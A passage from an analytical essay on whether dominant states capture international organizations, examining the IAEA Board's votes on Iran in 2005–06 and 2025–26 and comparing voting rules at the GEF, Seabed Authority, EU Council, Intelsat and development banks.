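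The Board did not make a finding in November 2003, and Goldschmidt attributes this mainly to a deal Iran had just made with Britain, France and Germany. Their foreign ministers went to Tehran on 21 October, and Iran agreed to cooperate with the inspectors, suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The ministers said that carrying out the deal "should enable the immediate situation to be resolved by the IAEA Board". Diplomats took this to mean that the three countries would not seek a referral to the Security Council in November if Iran kept its word.

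The first deal broke down in June 2004, when Iran announced that it would start making centrifuges again. A second deal, the Paris Agreement of November 2004, committed Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activities while it negotiated with the three governments. The United States pressed for a referral throughout, but the Europeans withheld their support.

On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart a plant near Isfahan that converts processed uranium ore into gas for centrifuges. According to Langenbach, Iran gave this notice four days before it received the long-term European offer promised in the Paris Agreement. The restart was legal because Iran's safeguards agreement allowed conversion under inspection and Iran's earlier suspension of conversion was voluntary. But it ended the negotiations, and the Europeans joined the American campaign for a referral.

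The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. According to an IAEA statement on that year's inspections, the finding concerned the breaches detailed in the report of November 2003. The Board had therefore had these facts for 22 months when it made the finding, which came after Iran withdrew a concession it had never been legally required to make.

Even then the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council. The first European draft would have done so immediately, but it proved too controversial, according to Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Russia and China wanted to keep the matter in Vienna. The final text left the "timing and content" of the report for the Board to decide later, and the Europeans dropped their attempt to make ElBaradei report back by November. Twenty-two members voted for the resolution, Venezuela voted against, and twelve abstained.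 The Board nearly always decides by consensus. It had voted on such an issue only twice in the previous two decades, both times over North Korea, according to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005).

### Who changed sides

On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have Iran's case reported to the Security Council. Ten seats had changed hands since September, so the totals alone don't show how many governments changed their minds. The table compares the lists in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

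| Members | September 2005 | February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 members, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India and South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka, Yemen | Abstained | Yes |
| Algeria, South Africa | Abstained | Abstained |
| Venezuela | No | No |
| Ten members that left the Board | 5 yes, 5 abstained | – |
| Ten members that joined it | – | 5 yes, 3 abstained, 2 no |

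Five members that had voted yes left the Board, and five new members voted yes, so the rise in yes votes from 22 to 27 came entirely from five members that switched from abstention. As a group, the new members were less favourable to the United States than those they replaced, because two of them, Cuba and Syria, voted no.

Russia and China changed their votes after a compromise with the United States and the three European governments on 30 January. They accepted a report to the Security Council, and in return the Council would take no action until the Board met again in March. Kerr explains in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that the United States and the Europeans had also spent months supporting a Russian plan to enrich Iran's uranium in Russia, largely to win Moscow over. American officials expected China to soften its position if Russia did.

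The sponsors did not need Russia's or China's vote to pass the resolution. They needed the two countries' support because either could veto any further action by the Security Council, and a veto would have made the report to the Council nearly useless. A member's power in one organization can thus carry over into another. Although no member of the IAEA Board has a veto, Russia and China had something close to one on this question.

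Iran's conduct also made a yes vote easier. On 3 January it announced that it would resume research on centrifuges, and within days it removed IAEA seals from its equipment. This may explain why Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen changed their votes, or they may have followed Russia and China. The United States had cut Yemen's aid after the 1990 vote on Iraq, but there is no comparable evidence of a threat this time.

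### India's two votes

The best evidence of American pressure concerns India, which voted yes both times. In July 2005 the United States had agreed to supply India with nuclear fuel and technology, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT. The US Congress still had to approve the deal, and some members warned India to cooperate over Iran.

India's official explanation of its September vote is hard to reconcile with the vote itself. The Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) calls the finding of non-compliance "not justified" and denies that the situation threatened international peace. It says India supported the resolution because the text allowed more time for diplomacy and kept the matter within the IAEA. Those were good reasons to prefer this text to the earlier draft, but they would have justified an abstention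 equally well.

The pressure became public in January 2006, when the US ambassador to India, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the nuclear deal would "die in the Congress" if India did not vote to refer Iran. The embassy confirmed the quotation (CBS News, *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal*), while the State Department said Mulford was speaking for himself (Lawrence Journal-World, *U.S. ambassador*). India's Ministry of External Affairs replied that the government would "categorically reject" any link between the deal and its vote (*Statement by Ministry of External Affairs Spokesperson*, 2006).

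Indian officials then told Reuters that India planned to abstain. "We cannot vote with the US after his comments," one of them said, according to The Daily Star's *Mulford Effect* (2006). A few days later India voted yes. Mulford's warning might explain the reversal, but so might the compromise with Russia and China, which the six governments reached the same day the officials spoke. India had worried about siding with the West against Iran, and after the compromise it could vote with all five permanent members of the Security Council.

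Prime Minister Manmohan Singh made this point to parliament later that month and said that the vote reflected India's "independent judgement of our national interests" (Singh (2006), in *Statement regarding India's vote on the Iran Nuclear Issue*). He also gave a security reason, saying that Iran had obtained some of its technology from India's neighbourhood, by which he evidently meant Pakistan. Rupchand Pal, another member of parliament, retorted that Singh had concealed more than he revealed by leaving out the American pressure.

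Stephen Rademaker, who had run nonproliferation policy at the State Department, later contradicted Singh. He told a New Delhi think tank in February 2007, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced." Varadarajan, who heard the talk and strongly opposed both votes, reported the remark in *More on Rademaker, India and Iran* (2007). Mulford disowned it, and Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador, said that the press had misquoted Rademaker. According to Varadarajan, Rademaker himself did not claim to have been misquoted. By then he was working for a lobbying firm that represented the Indian government, which makes the admission more surprising. But he may not have been among the officials who negotiated the nuclear deal, and he was speaking about another government's motives.

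The United States clearly put pressure on India, and this probably affected India's vote in September, when India supported the resolution despite rejecting its central finding. The effect of the pressure in February is less certain. Both resolutions would still have passed, by 21 to 2 and 26 to 4, if India had voted no. American officials presumably wanted India's vote because wide support brings legitimacy, which James Baker had also sought over Iraq. Support from a leading developing country also weakened Iran's claim that the West was trying to deny developing countries nuclear technology.

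Iran put pressure on voters too. By 19 October 2005 it had banned imports from several countries that had voted for the September resolution, according to Langenbach. India hoped for a gas pipeline from Iran, so it had something to lose whichever way it voted.

### The failed attempt to replace ElBaradei

While pressing for a referral, the United States also tried to deny ElBaradei a third term because of disputes over policy. He had disagreed with Washington over inspections in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and he would not say that Iran's breaches should lead to a finding of non-compliance. Washington based its formal objection on a non-binding recommendation that heads of UN bodies serve no more than two terms. Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* cites a Washington Post report that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats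 and was searching them for grounds to force him out.

The Board needs a two-thirds majority to choose a Director General, so twelve of its 35 members could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment. In April 2005 the United States appeared to be the only member opposed, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). The Board postponed its decision until June, which gave Washington time to look for a rival candidate. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* reports that nobody would stand after France, Germany and some developing countries declared their support for ElBaradei. The United States gave up, and the Board approved him by consensus on 13 June.

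Three years earlier, José Bustani had lost his post at the chemical weapons agency because many states abstained instead of defending him. Allies of the United States openly supported ElBaradei. He was also seeking a new term, so abstentions could not have removed him the way they had removed Bustani.

There is no good evidence that ElBaradei agreed to be tougher on Iran in return for US acceptance of his reappointment. Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* cites an unnamed Western diplomat who said that the United States had accepted him in the hope that he would be tougher. ElBaradei's report that September called greater Iranian openness "indispensable and overdue". But after the vote he welcomed the fact that the issue remained "very much here in Vienna" (Lewis 2005, *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda*), which was not what Washington wanted.

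### South Korea, Egypt and Libya

The test for capture is whether an organization treats similar cases differently because of who is involved. The Board considered three other states with undeclared nuclear work at about the same time as it considered Iran.

South Korea, an American ally, admitted in August 2004 that government scientists had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They made only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 percent on average, but some of it reached 77 percent, theoretically enough for a weapon. In 1982 scientists had also tried to separate plutonium, the other main bomb material, from fuel containing about 0.7 grams of it. South Korea had not been open about any of this. It twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, and insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation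 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. A diplomat in Vienna doubted this because the work had involved 14 government scientists, expensive equipment and earlier efforts to deceive the agency (Arms Control Today's *IAEA*). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that ElBaradei's report repeated the government's explanation without comment. The objection is a little unfair, because the report also says the IAEA would further investigate the claim that only the institute's president had authorized the experiments.

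On 26 November 2004 the Board called South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern" but made no finding and did not report them to the Security Council. The chair's statement mentions the small quantities, South Korea's cooperation since August and the absence of any sign that the work had continued (IAEA (2004)). Before the investigation ended, the US State Department, which was urging the Board to refer Iran, said that it did not regard the South Korean experiments as "nuclear weapons activities" (Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*).

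Egypt's case followed in February 2005. The country had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some enriched fuel rods. Between 1990 and 2003 it had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories, which is a step towards extracting bomb material. Egyptian scientists had published some of this research, and the quantities were small. The Board again made no finding and, unlike in the South Korean case, did not ask for the report to be made public. According to *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt 2009), inspectors later found more undeclared material in Egypt, as well as particles of highly enriched uranium that the secretariat was slow to report to the Board.

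Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and agreed to give it up. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution, but "for information purposes only". The Council responded by welcoming Libya's cooperation, and the United States began to lift its own sanctions the same month.

| State | Evidence of concealment or a military purpose | Cooperation once discovered | Board's response |
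|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Long concealment, and a military purpose was plausible | Partial, then declining | No finding in 2003, finding in 2005, report in 2006 |
| Libya | Admitted weapons programme | Full | Finding and report together in 2004 |
| South Korea | Early denials and refused visits, but no sign of military involvement | Active | No finding |
| Egypt | No sign of deliberate concealment or military involvement | Active | No finding |

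Goldschmidt argues that all four states had clearly failed to comply, since failing to declare nuclear material for many years cannot be a mere slip in reporting. He accepts that the cases of Iran and Egypt were "very different". Iran's more extensive deception was a good reason to treat it more severely.

The Libyan case shows that the Board could have made a finding against South Korea and Egypt without punishing them. It could have reported them for information only and praised their cooperation, as Goldschmidt still wanted it to do in 2009. He thinks politics played a dominant part in sparing South Korea. The country was taking part in international talks on North Korea's weapons, and a report to the Security Council would have been embarrassing. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. The 2003 deal with Iran therefore probably helped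 South Korea, and South Korea's treatment then became a precedent for Egypt's.

In September 2005 South Korea, by then a member of the Board, voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Ten months earlier, the Board had chosen not to make the same finding against South Korea. Egypt had joined the Board by February 2006, when it voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

### Capture, delay or selective enforcement

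The United States waited more than two years for a referral, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had captured the Board. American policy was much the same in 2003 as in 2005, but the Board's response changed when the Europeans changed their position, and again when Russia and China did. The United States also failed to replace ElBaradei. It did press India, but India's vote was not needed, and the nuclear deal was a favour that Washington could offer or withhold without the IAEA.

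Varadarajan takes the opposite view, that both votes exceeded the Board's legal powers because nothing justified sending Iran's case to the Security Council. Iran has argued that inspectors never reported "non-compliance". Goldschmidt points out that the report on Libya did not use the word either, and he regards a breach of the obligation to comply as the same thing. Iran had hidden material that it was obliged to declare, and the Statute sets out what the Board is to do in that case. The Board's finding was correct, whatever its members' motives were.

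The evidence of American interference is better in an older dispute over technical help. Varadarajan cites a report in the newsletter Nuclear Fuel that IAEA experts recommended helping an Iranian research centre in 1983, and that the United States "directly intervened" to discourage it. A former American official boasted, "We stopped that in its tracks." The Statute forbids making assistance subject to political conditions that are incompatible with its provisions, so the agency seems to have departed from its standards at one member's request. But this is a single case based on anonymous sources, and the IAEA might have had its own doubts about helping a country at war with Iraq.

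Another explanation is that the Board enforced the rules correctly but politics delayed it. This fits the Iranian case well. The Board knew of the breaches in 2003, and the three European governments used the threat of a non-compliance finding to win a suspension of enrichment. The delay had some benefit, since Iran did little enrichment work for much of that time. But Iran also learned from the delay that a finding depended on what it conceded in negotiations, which made the finding look political when it came.

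The record as a whole better fits the view that the finding of non-compliance against Iran was correct but the Board enforced its rules selectively. Delay does not explain why South Korea and Egypt never received such a finding. The Board applied Article XII.C to Iran after Iran had defied several powerful states, but did not apply it to South Korea and Egypt, which were cooperating and had good relations with the United States. If the Board departed from its standards in anyone's favour, it did so for those two states.

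American capture is a doubtful explanation for this selectivity. The United States spoke up for South Korea, but there is no evidence that it did the same for Egypt, which was influential among developing countries. The difference in treatment began with the secretariat, whose reports accused Iran and Libya of "breaches" but South Korea and Egypt only of "failures" to report. ElBaradei signed all four reports, and for part of that time Washington was trying to get rid of him. A broad reluctance to embarrass cooperative states explains the two lenient decisions at least as well as American influence does.

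### The same sequence in 2025 and 2026

After the 2015 nuclear agreement collapsed, the Board again took years to make a finding. Inspectors were asking Iran about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Board resolutions in June 2020 and in June and November 2022 called on Iran to answer but contained no formal finding of non-compliance (Kerr 2023, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). The Board adopted two more resolutions in 2024.

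On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions (MyJoyOnline). Two members did not vote (Saudi Gazette). The resolution postponed reporting this to the Security Council, in nearly the same words as in 2005.

Israel attacked Iran immediately afterwards, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors lost access to those sites and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb. In June 2026 the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining stocks and let inspectors verify them, according to The Express Tribune (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and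 Germany sponsored the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger opposed it (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| Report, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| Finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| Report, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

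Both times, the Board separated its finding of non-compliance from its report to the Security Council, although Article XII.C requires it to report any non-compliance it finds. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, so the Board could wait a little over four months in 2005–06 and fifteen months in 2025–26. Postponing the report lets members agree that a state has broken the rules before they agree on what should follow, and it lets the resolution's sponsors use the threat of a report in bargaining.

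The same Western governments led the effort against Iran each time and won a majority even as the Board's elected members changed. Pressure on individual voters, such as India in 2005, is unlikely to explain such a lasting majority by itself. A simpler explanation is that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement and most members would support, or at least tolerate, saying so. The many abstentions suggest that a good number of members doubted the sponsors' motives or did not want to choose a side.

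Russia and China made the greatest difference to what happened next. In 2006 the sponsors gave up immediate action to win their support, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2026 the sponsors went ahead without them, as the Board's rules allowed, but eight days later Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel that was supposed to monitor sanctions on Iran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". Although no single state could block the Board's judgment under majority voting, Russia and China could still block action on it in the Council.

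Referrals have also made the inspectors' work harder. After the 2006 vote, Iran stopped following the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA had to remove cameras and seals that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. Iran's cooperation also deteriorated sharply after the 2025 finding, though the attacks that immediately followed are probably the larger reason. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that favours diplomacy with Iran, argues that another resolution cannot repair the damage done by war and by the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement.

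Iran has a stronger objection to the 2026 referral than it had to the one in 2006. Its foreign ministry complained that the resolution demanded access to damaged sites without mentioning who had damaged them, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The United States had bombed some of the sites, and it then sponsored and voted for a resolution about Iran's failure to open them. It therefore helped judge Iran's compliance after making inspection harder. Nothing in the IAEA's Statute required it to abstain. The attacks do not excuse the failures the Board identified in June 2025, which came first, and Iran still has to account for its uranium.

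## Voting rules that limit a dominant member

A voting rule has resisted capture only if the organization decided against its dominant member on something that member cared about, and the member then stayed and complied. This has happened in few organizations. One example is the IAEA, whose Board kept Mohamed ElBaradei as director general in 2005 although the United States had wanted him out. The United States stayed in the agency and continued to work with him.

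To show that a voting rule limits a dominant member, an organization must have decided against that member, and the member must have stayed. If the organization has never decided against it, the rule may be weak, or the member may never have asked for anything improper. If the member loses and leaves, the others keep control of a poorer organization. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes this outcome at UNESCO in 1984. Every state had one vote, and the United States was often on the losing side while paying the largest share of the budget. It asked for a rule that decisions must have the support of the major contributors. The other members refused, and the United States left for nearly twenty years.

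This standard will miss some successes, because a powerful member that expects to lose a vote may drop a bad proposal before any outsider hears of it.

### Counting money and members

A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts, usually one weighted by financial contribution and one that gives each member one vote. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, adopted this rule in 1994. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004), a paper for the German development ministry, explains that donors accepted the rule because developing countries, which had objected to the World Bank's dominance of the GEF's pilot phase, had unusual bargaining power. Nobody could protect forests and species in the South without their cooperation. Donors wanted votes to follow money and recipients wanted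 one vote per country, so the two sides agreed to require both majorities.

The GEF's Council has 32 members, of whom 16 come from developing countries, 14 from developed ones and two from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union (GEF (2024)). It tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60 percent of the money. A Council member who represents several countries may split their votes, which directors at the IMF and the World Bank cannot do.

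Suppose ten states share a fund. Member A pays 40 percent of the budget, B pays 15, C pays 10, and the other seven pay 5 percent each. A wants to finance a weak project in a friendly country, and B and C agree. Together the three pay 65 percent of the budget, which is enough to pass the project if approval requires only the support of members who pay 60 percent. If approval also requires 60 percent of the members, the project fails because only three of the necessary six support it.

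The table applies Coleman's two measures of power to all 1,024 possible line-ups of these ten states.

| | 60% of the money | 60% of the money and of the members |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that can pass a decision | 43% | 25% |
| A's power to initiate | 75% | 33% |
| A's power to prevent | 99.5% | 99.2% |

A double majority, which also counts members, removes more than half of A's power to pass proposals but almost none of its power to block them. It therefore protects better against capture, which usually requires a decision in the dominant member's favour, than against deadlock. It also gives any five members the power to block a proposal, even if together they pay only a quarter of the budget.

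The GEF's record does not meet the standard. In the early 2000s the United States pressed it to divide its money among countries partly by how well they were governed and how well earlier projects had gone. Many recipients disliked the idea, but the Council adopted such a system in 2005 without a formal vote. Recipients could have used the head count to block it, but they also needed donors to keep paying. Contributors meet every four years to refill the fund and discuss its strategy and priorities (GEF (2025)). If recipients outvote donors in the Council, the fund may be smaller after the next round.

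GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) includes a draft decision in which the Assembly of all participants approves changes to the founding text by consensus. The United States therefore can't replace the double majority with weighted voting unless recipients agree, and recipients can't strengthen it without US agreement.

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further by giving donors and recipients seven seats each. A decision needs two thirds of the fourteen votes, which means ten, and a majority of each group. Seven donors voting together therefore need the support of four recipients, rather than the three they would need under the two-thirds rule alone.

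Jakobeit reports that the Fund had decided everything by consensus up to 2004, and that both sides' early worries about the voting rule mattered little. Members cooperated well, but this is weak evidence that the rule works, because the United States had little reason to want an improper decision from the Fund and equal seats may have had nothing to prevent. Donors pledged $965 million for 2024 to 2026, of which the largest contributor pays about a fifth, or some $70 million a year. American companies made many of the substitute chemicals, and everyone benefits from an intact ozone layer.

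Jakobeit proposed a trial at the World Bank that would have been more revealing, but the Bank never ran it. For two years, the board would have used a double majority for projects and appointments only, leaving the budget and general policy to consensus to avoid endangering the Bank's credit rating. At the time, eight of the 24 directors represented both rich and poor countries, and each of them would have cast two votes.

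### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority has a Council of 36 members, some of them grouped by economic interest. Four are large consumers of the minerals found on the ocean floor, four are the biggest investors in mining them, and four export the same minerals from mines on land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. Under the 1994 agreement that set the voting rule, a decision needs two thirds of the Council and no majority against it in any chamber. This is looser than Forethought's description, in which all four chambers must vote in favour, because a chamber that abstains does not block a decision. But three states in a chamber of four can stop a decision that the other 33 support.

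The agreement also reverses the default for mining applications. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a company's plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it, so any one chamber can prevent a rejection that the others support.

These rules were meant to bring in the United States, and the agreement reserves a seat for it in the consumers' chamber. The Clinton administration signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the United States could have blocked most decisions with the support of two allies in its chamber of four.

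The United States is not a member of the Authority, so the chambers have never had to restrain it, and no Council vote has tested them against China, the most powerful member. The chambers also don't apply to the Authority's most important decision, the adoption of rules for commercial mining, which needs consensus. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause that gave the Council two years to finish those rules. The deadline passed in July 2023, and at the end of 2025 the Council still had not agreed on them.

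In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within a week a subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian firm behind Nauru's application, applied for a permit, and the firm blamed delays at the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's head objected that no state may license such mining alone. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether companies holding the Authority's exploration contracts were breaking them, which is about as much as it can do. The Authority has some power over the company but none over the United States, which never accepted its rules. In January 2026 the American government let companies apply for exploration and mining rights in one step.

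### States and population in the EU

The Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU laws, normally passes a law when at least 55 percent of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, the largest member, has about 19 percent, so it cannot block a law alone, and even with France and one other large state it would be one member short. Forethought notes that decisions on tax and security still need unanimity, so every member has a veto in the areas where governments are most protective of their powers.

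In October 2024, Germany lost a vote on a proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to impose tariffs of up to 35 percent on Chinese electric cars. German carmakers sell heavily in China and feared retaliation. Ten states voted for the tariffs, Germany and four others voted against, and twelve abstained. The tariffs took effect, and Germany has collected them at its own ports.

This case meets the standard better than any at the GEF or the Seabed Authority, but the result owed much to a rule that lets tariffs proceed by default. The ten states in favour fell well short of the majority normally required. For tariffs of this kind, however, the Commission may go ahead unless fifteen states with 65 percent of the population vote against. Germany therefore needed a majority to stop the tariffs, but only five states, with about 23 percent of the population, voted against them.

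Germany did better when failure to agree worked in its favour. In March 2023 the EU was about to adopt a law ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035. Parliament and governments had already agreed on the text, but Germany withheld its support at the last moment. Italy, Poland and Bulgaria also had objections, and the four together could block the law. Germany dropped its opposition after the Commission promised a way to keep selling cars that run only on synthetic fuel. When a law needs a majority of both states and population, a large member can still win concessions, but it has to find partners first.

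### Intelsat's shrinking American share

The United States dominated Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, but agreed in advance to lose some of its votes, which is rare for a dominant member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's early history and proposes copying parts of it for a joint AI project. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a shared system served both aims better. In 1964 it signed temporary agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, and promised to negotiate permanent ones later.

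Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected telephone traffic, including domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Forethought says this share started at 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, because new members could take no more than 17 percent of the votes in total. But a 17 percent cut would reduce 60.1 percent to 49.9 percent, so the true starting share was probably nearer 61 percent.

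| Period | American share of votes | What an important decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1973 | About 61%, never below 50.5% | American votes plus 12.5 points from other members, or 8.5 points on some questions after 60 days |
| From 1973 | At most 40% | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors whatever their votes |

The temporary rules gave Europe very little power. Nothing could pass without the United States. If the Europeans refused to approve a budget, a contract or a launch, the United States could wait two months and pass it with Canada, Japan and Australia, whose combined 8.5 percent of the votes was exactly enough. Comsat, a private American company, also managed the system. Most decisions were unanimous, which is unsurprising given how little the Europeans could achieve by opposing them.

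The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any governor's votes at 40 percent and shared the excess equally among the others. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, publishes the text. The cap alone would have left the United States a veto, since 40 percent is more than the third needed to block a two-thirds majority. But the agreement also let any 22 governors on a board of 25 pass a decision even if the United States voted against it, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one. Sharing the excess equally also helped the smallest governors most in proportion to their size.

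The American share kept falling as more countries joined and used the satellites. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and Comsat held 19 percent, still the largest share, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996).

The 1973 change comes close to meeting the standard. The United States lost its majority, Comsat lost management of the system by 1979, and other members won the right to set up regional satellites, which the United States had wanted to keep out. The United States stayed and complied. But it had expected these losses and had accepted them in exchange for early control. By 1973 it had already won the decision it cared about most, a system of high-orbit satellites that could reach poor countries with cheap ground stations.

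Intelsat's voting rules faced a harder test in 1984, when President Reagan decided to let American companies compete with the organization. In January 1985 Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. Every member except the United States supported it. The United States licensed the competitors anyway and remained a member, and the first private American satellite for international traffic was launched in 1988. The treaty let Intelsat formally object to a rival system that would do it serious economic harm, but Intelsat had no way to enforce an objection and did not try to.

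By then, American power over Intelsat came more from customers than from votes. About half of Intelsat's traffic began or ended in the United States, according to the Cato Institute, and only American routes were busy enough to attract a large competitor. In the 1990s Congress used this market to push Intelsat into private ownership. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) describes Intelsat as an organization that the United States "can influence, but not control". The committee's bill therefore barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it became a private company, and threatened American withdrawal if it had not become one by 2002.

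Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Developing countries had been the most reluctant, according to GAO, because they feared losing basic services that private firms might not provide. The members had nevertheless voted for privatization in 1999, before Congress passed its law, and Intelsat's own managers complained that it was losing business to undersea cables because it made decisions slowly. American pressure probably did more to hasten the change and shape its terms than to cause it. The members secured one protection, a small intergovernmental body to make sure the company kept serving the countries that depended on it.

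### Two banks with Chinese capital

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, weights votes mainly by capital. China has about 26.5 percent of the votes, while Britain has around 3 percent and the Netherlands 1 percent, according to Forethought. The largest decisions, such as electing the president or raising capital, need a double majority of two thirds of the members and three quarters of the votes. China can block these decisions alone because it holds more than a quarter of the votes. Its position closely resembles that of the United States at the World Bank. Both of the AIIB's presidents have been Chinese.

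China can't veto ordinary loans at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), because they need only a simple majority. In June 2020 the bank approved $750 million for India two days after Chinese and Indian soldiers had killed one another in a border clash, and India has been its largest borrower. This record suggests that China has not used the bank to punish a rival. But nobody has shown that China tried to stop the loan, so the case doesn't show that the voting rules restrained it. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. Canada froze its participation, and the bank's internal review rejected the claim.

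The New Development Bank gives its five founders, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, equal shares. Its most important decisions need the support of four founders and two thirds of the votes, so no founder can block them alone. Russia lost in March 2022, when the bank stopped new business there days after the invasion of Ukraine, though Russia remained a member. But Russia was not the bank's dominant member, and the bank had to protect its access to Western investors, who might have stopped lending to it whatever its voting rule.

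Equal shares also limit what a bank can do, because the smallest member must contribute as much as the largest. Each founder subscribed $10 billion, which South Africa could manage with an economy less than a fortieth the size of China's. When the same five states set up a $100 billion emergency reserve, China promised $41 billion and received about 40 percent of the votes. China accepted equal votes where it contributed equally, and kept most of its foreign lending in state banks that it controls outright.

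### Getting round the rules

Rules that count members make small states' votes worth buying. In the example of ten states, A needed three more supporters and could buy the three cheapest votes among seven states. At the $16 million a year that Kuziemko and Werker estimated for a Security Council seat, A could win its majority for $48 million a year, much less than the value of a project worth several hundred million, though their estimate is a poor guide to the price of a vote elsewhere.

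The EU's population requirement is a good defence against vote buying. The fifteen smallest members can meet the 55 percent requirement for states, but they have less than 15 percent of the population. A buyer would still need several large countries, whose votes are expensive and whose governments are closely watched at home. Weighting votes by financial contribution has a similar effect on buyers outside the organization, but it does not help against a dominant member that already supplies most of the money.

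A member can also avoid a vote it might lose by withdrawing its money. The Green Climate Fund splits its 24 board seats equally between developed and developing countries, so no single donor controls the board. In 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion it had promised the fund, and in January 2026 it gave up its seat.

Lipscy argues that such threats work best where members have good alternatives. Any government can give development aid on its own or through another bank, but a worldwide financial crisis is hard to manage without a single large lender. When Japan demanded more influence in the 1980s and threatened to withhold contributions, it got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank than at the IMF. The same reasoning explains part of Intelsat's history. While it had almost no competitors, its members could hold the United States to the 1973 agreement. Once private satellites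 and cables could do the same work, the United States lost very little by refusing to comply.

Germany had no comparable alternative in 2024. It could not opt out of the tariff decision without leaving the EU's single market, which is worth far more to it than its carmakers' sales in China. The prospect of losing the single market can explain why Germany complied despite having a lot at stake, perhaps better than the voting rule does. A German port that refused to collect the duties would also have faced a case in the EU's courts.

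## Independent staff, judges and automatic rules

Voting rules such as double majorities change only how many governments must agree to a decision. An organization can instead give decisions to permanent staff, judges or outside experts, or adopt a rule that takes effect unless members act to stop it. A dominant member then has no vote to win, but governments still appoint the judges and pay the staff, so a state that dislikes their decisions can try to remove them or cut their funding.

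### Independence on paper and in practice

Economists such as Roland Vaubel have argued that independent staff will pursue larger budgets and more influence at the members' expense. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), sees member governments as the greater danger. Governments create an organization to serve a common interest, but once it exists they have an incentive to use it for their own national interests. Staff, by contrast, usually gain money and influence when their organization does its job well.

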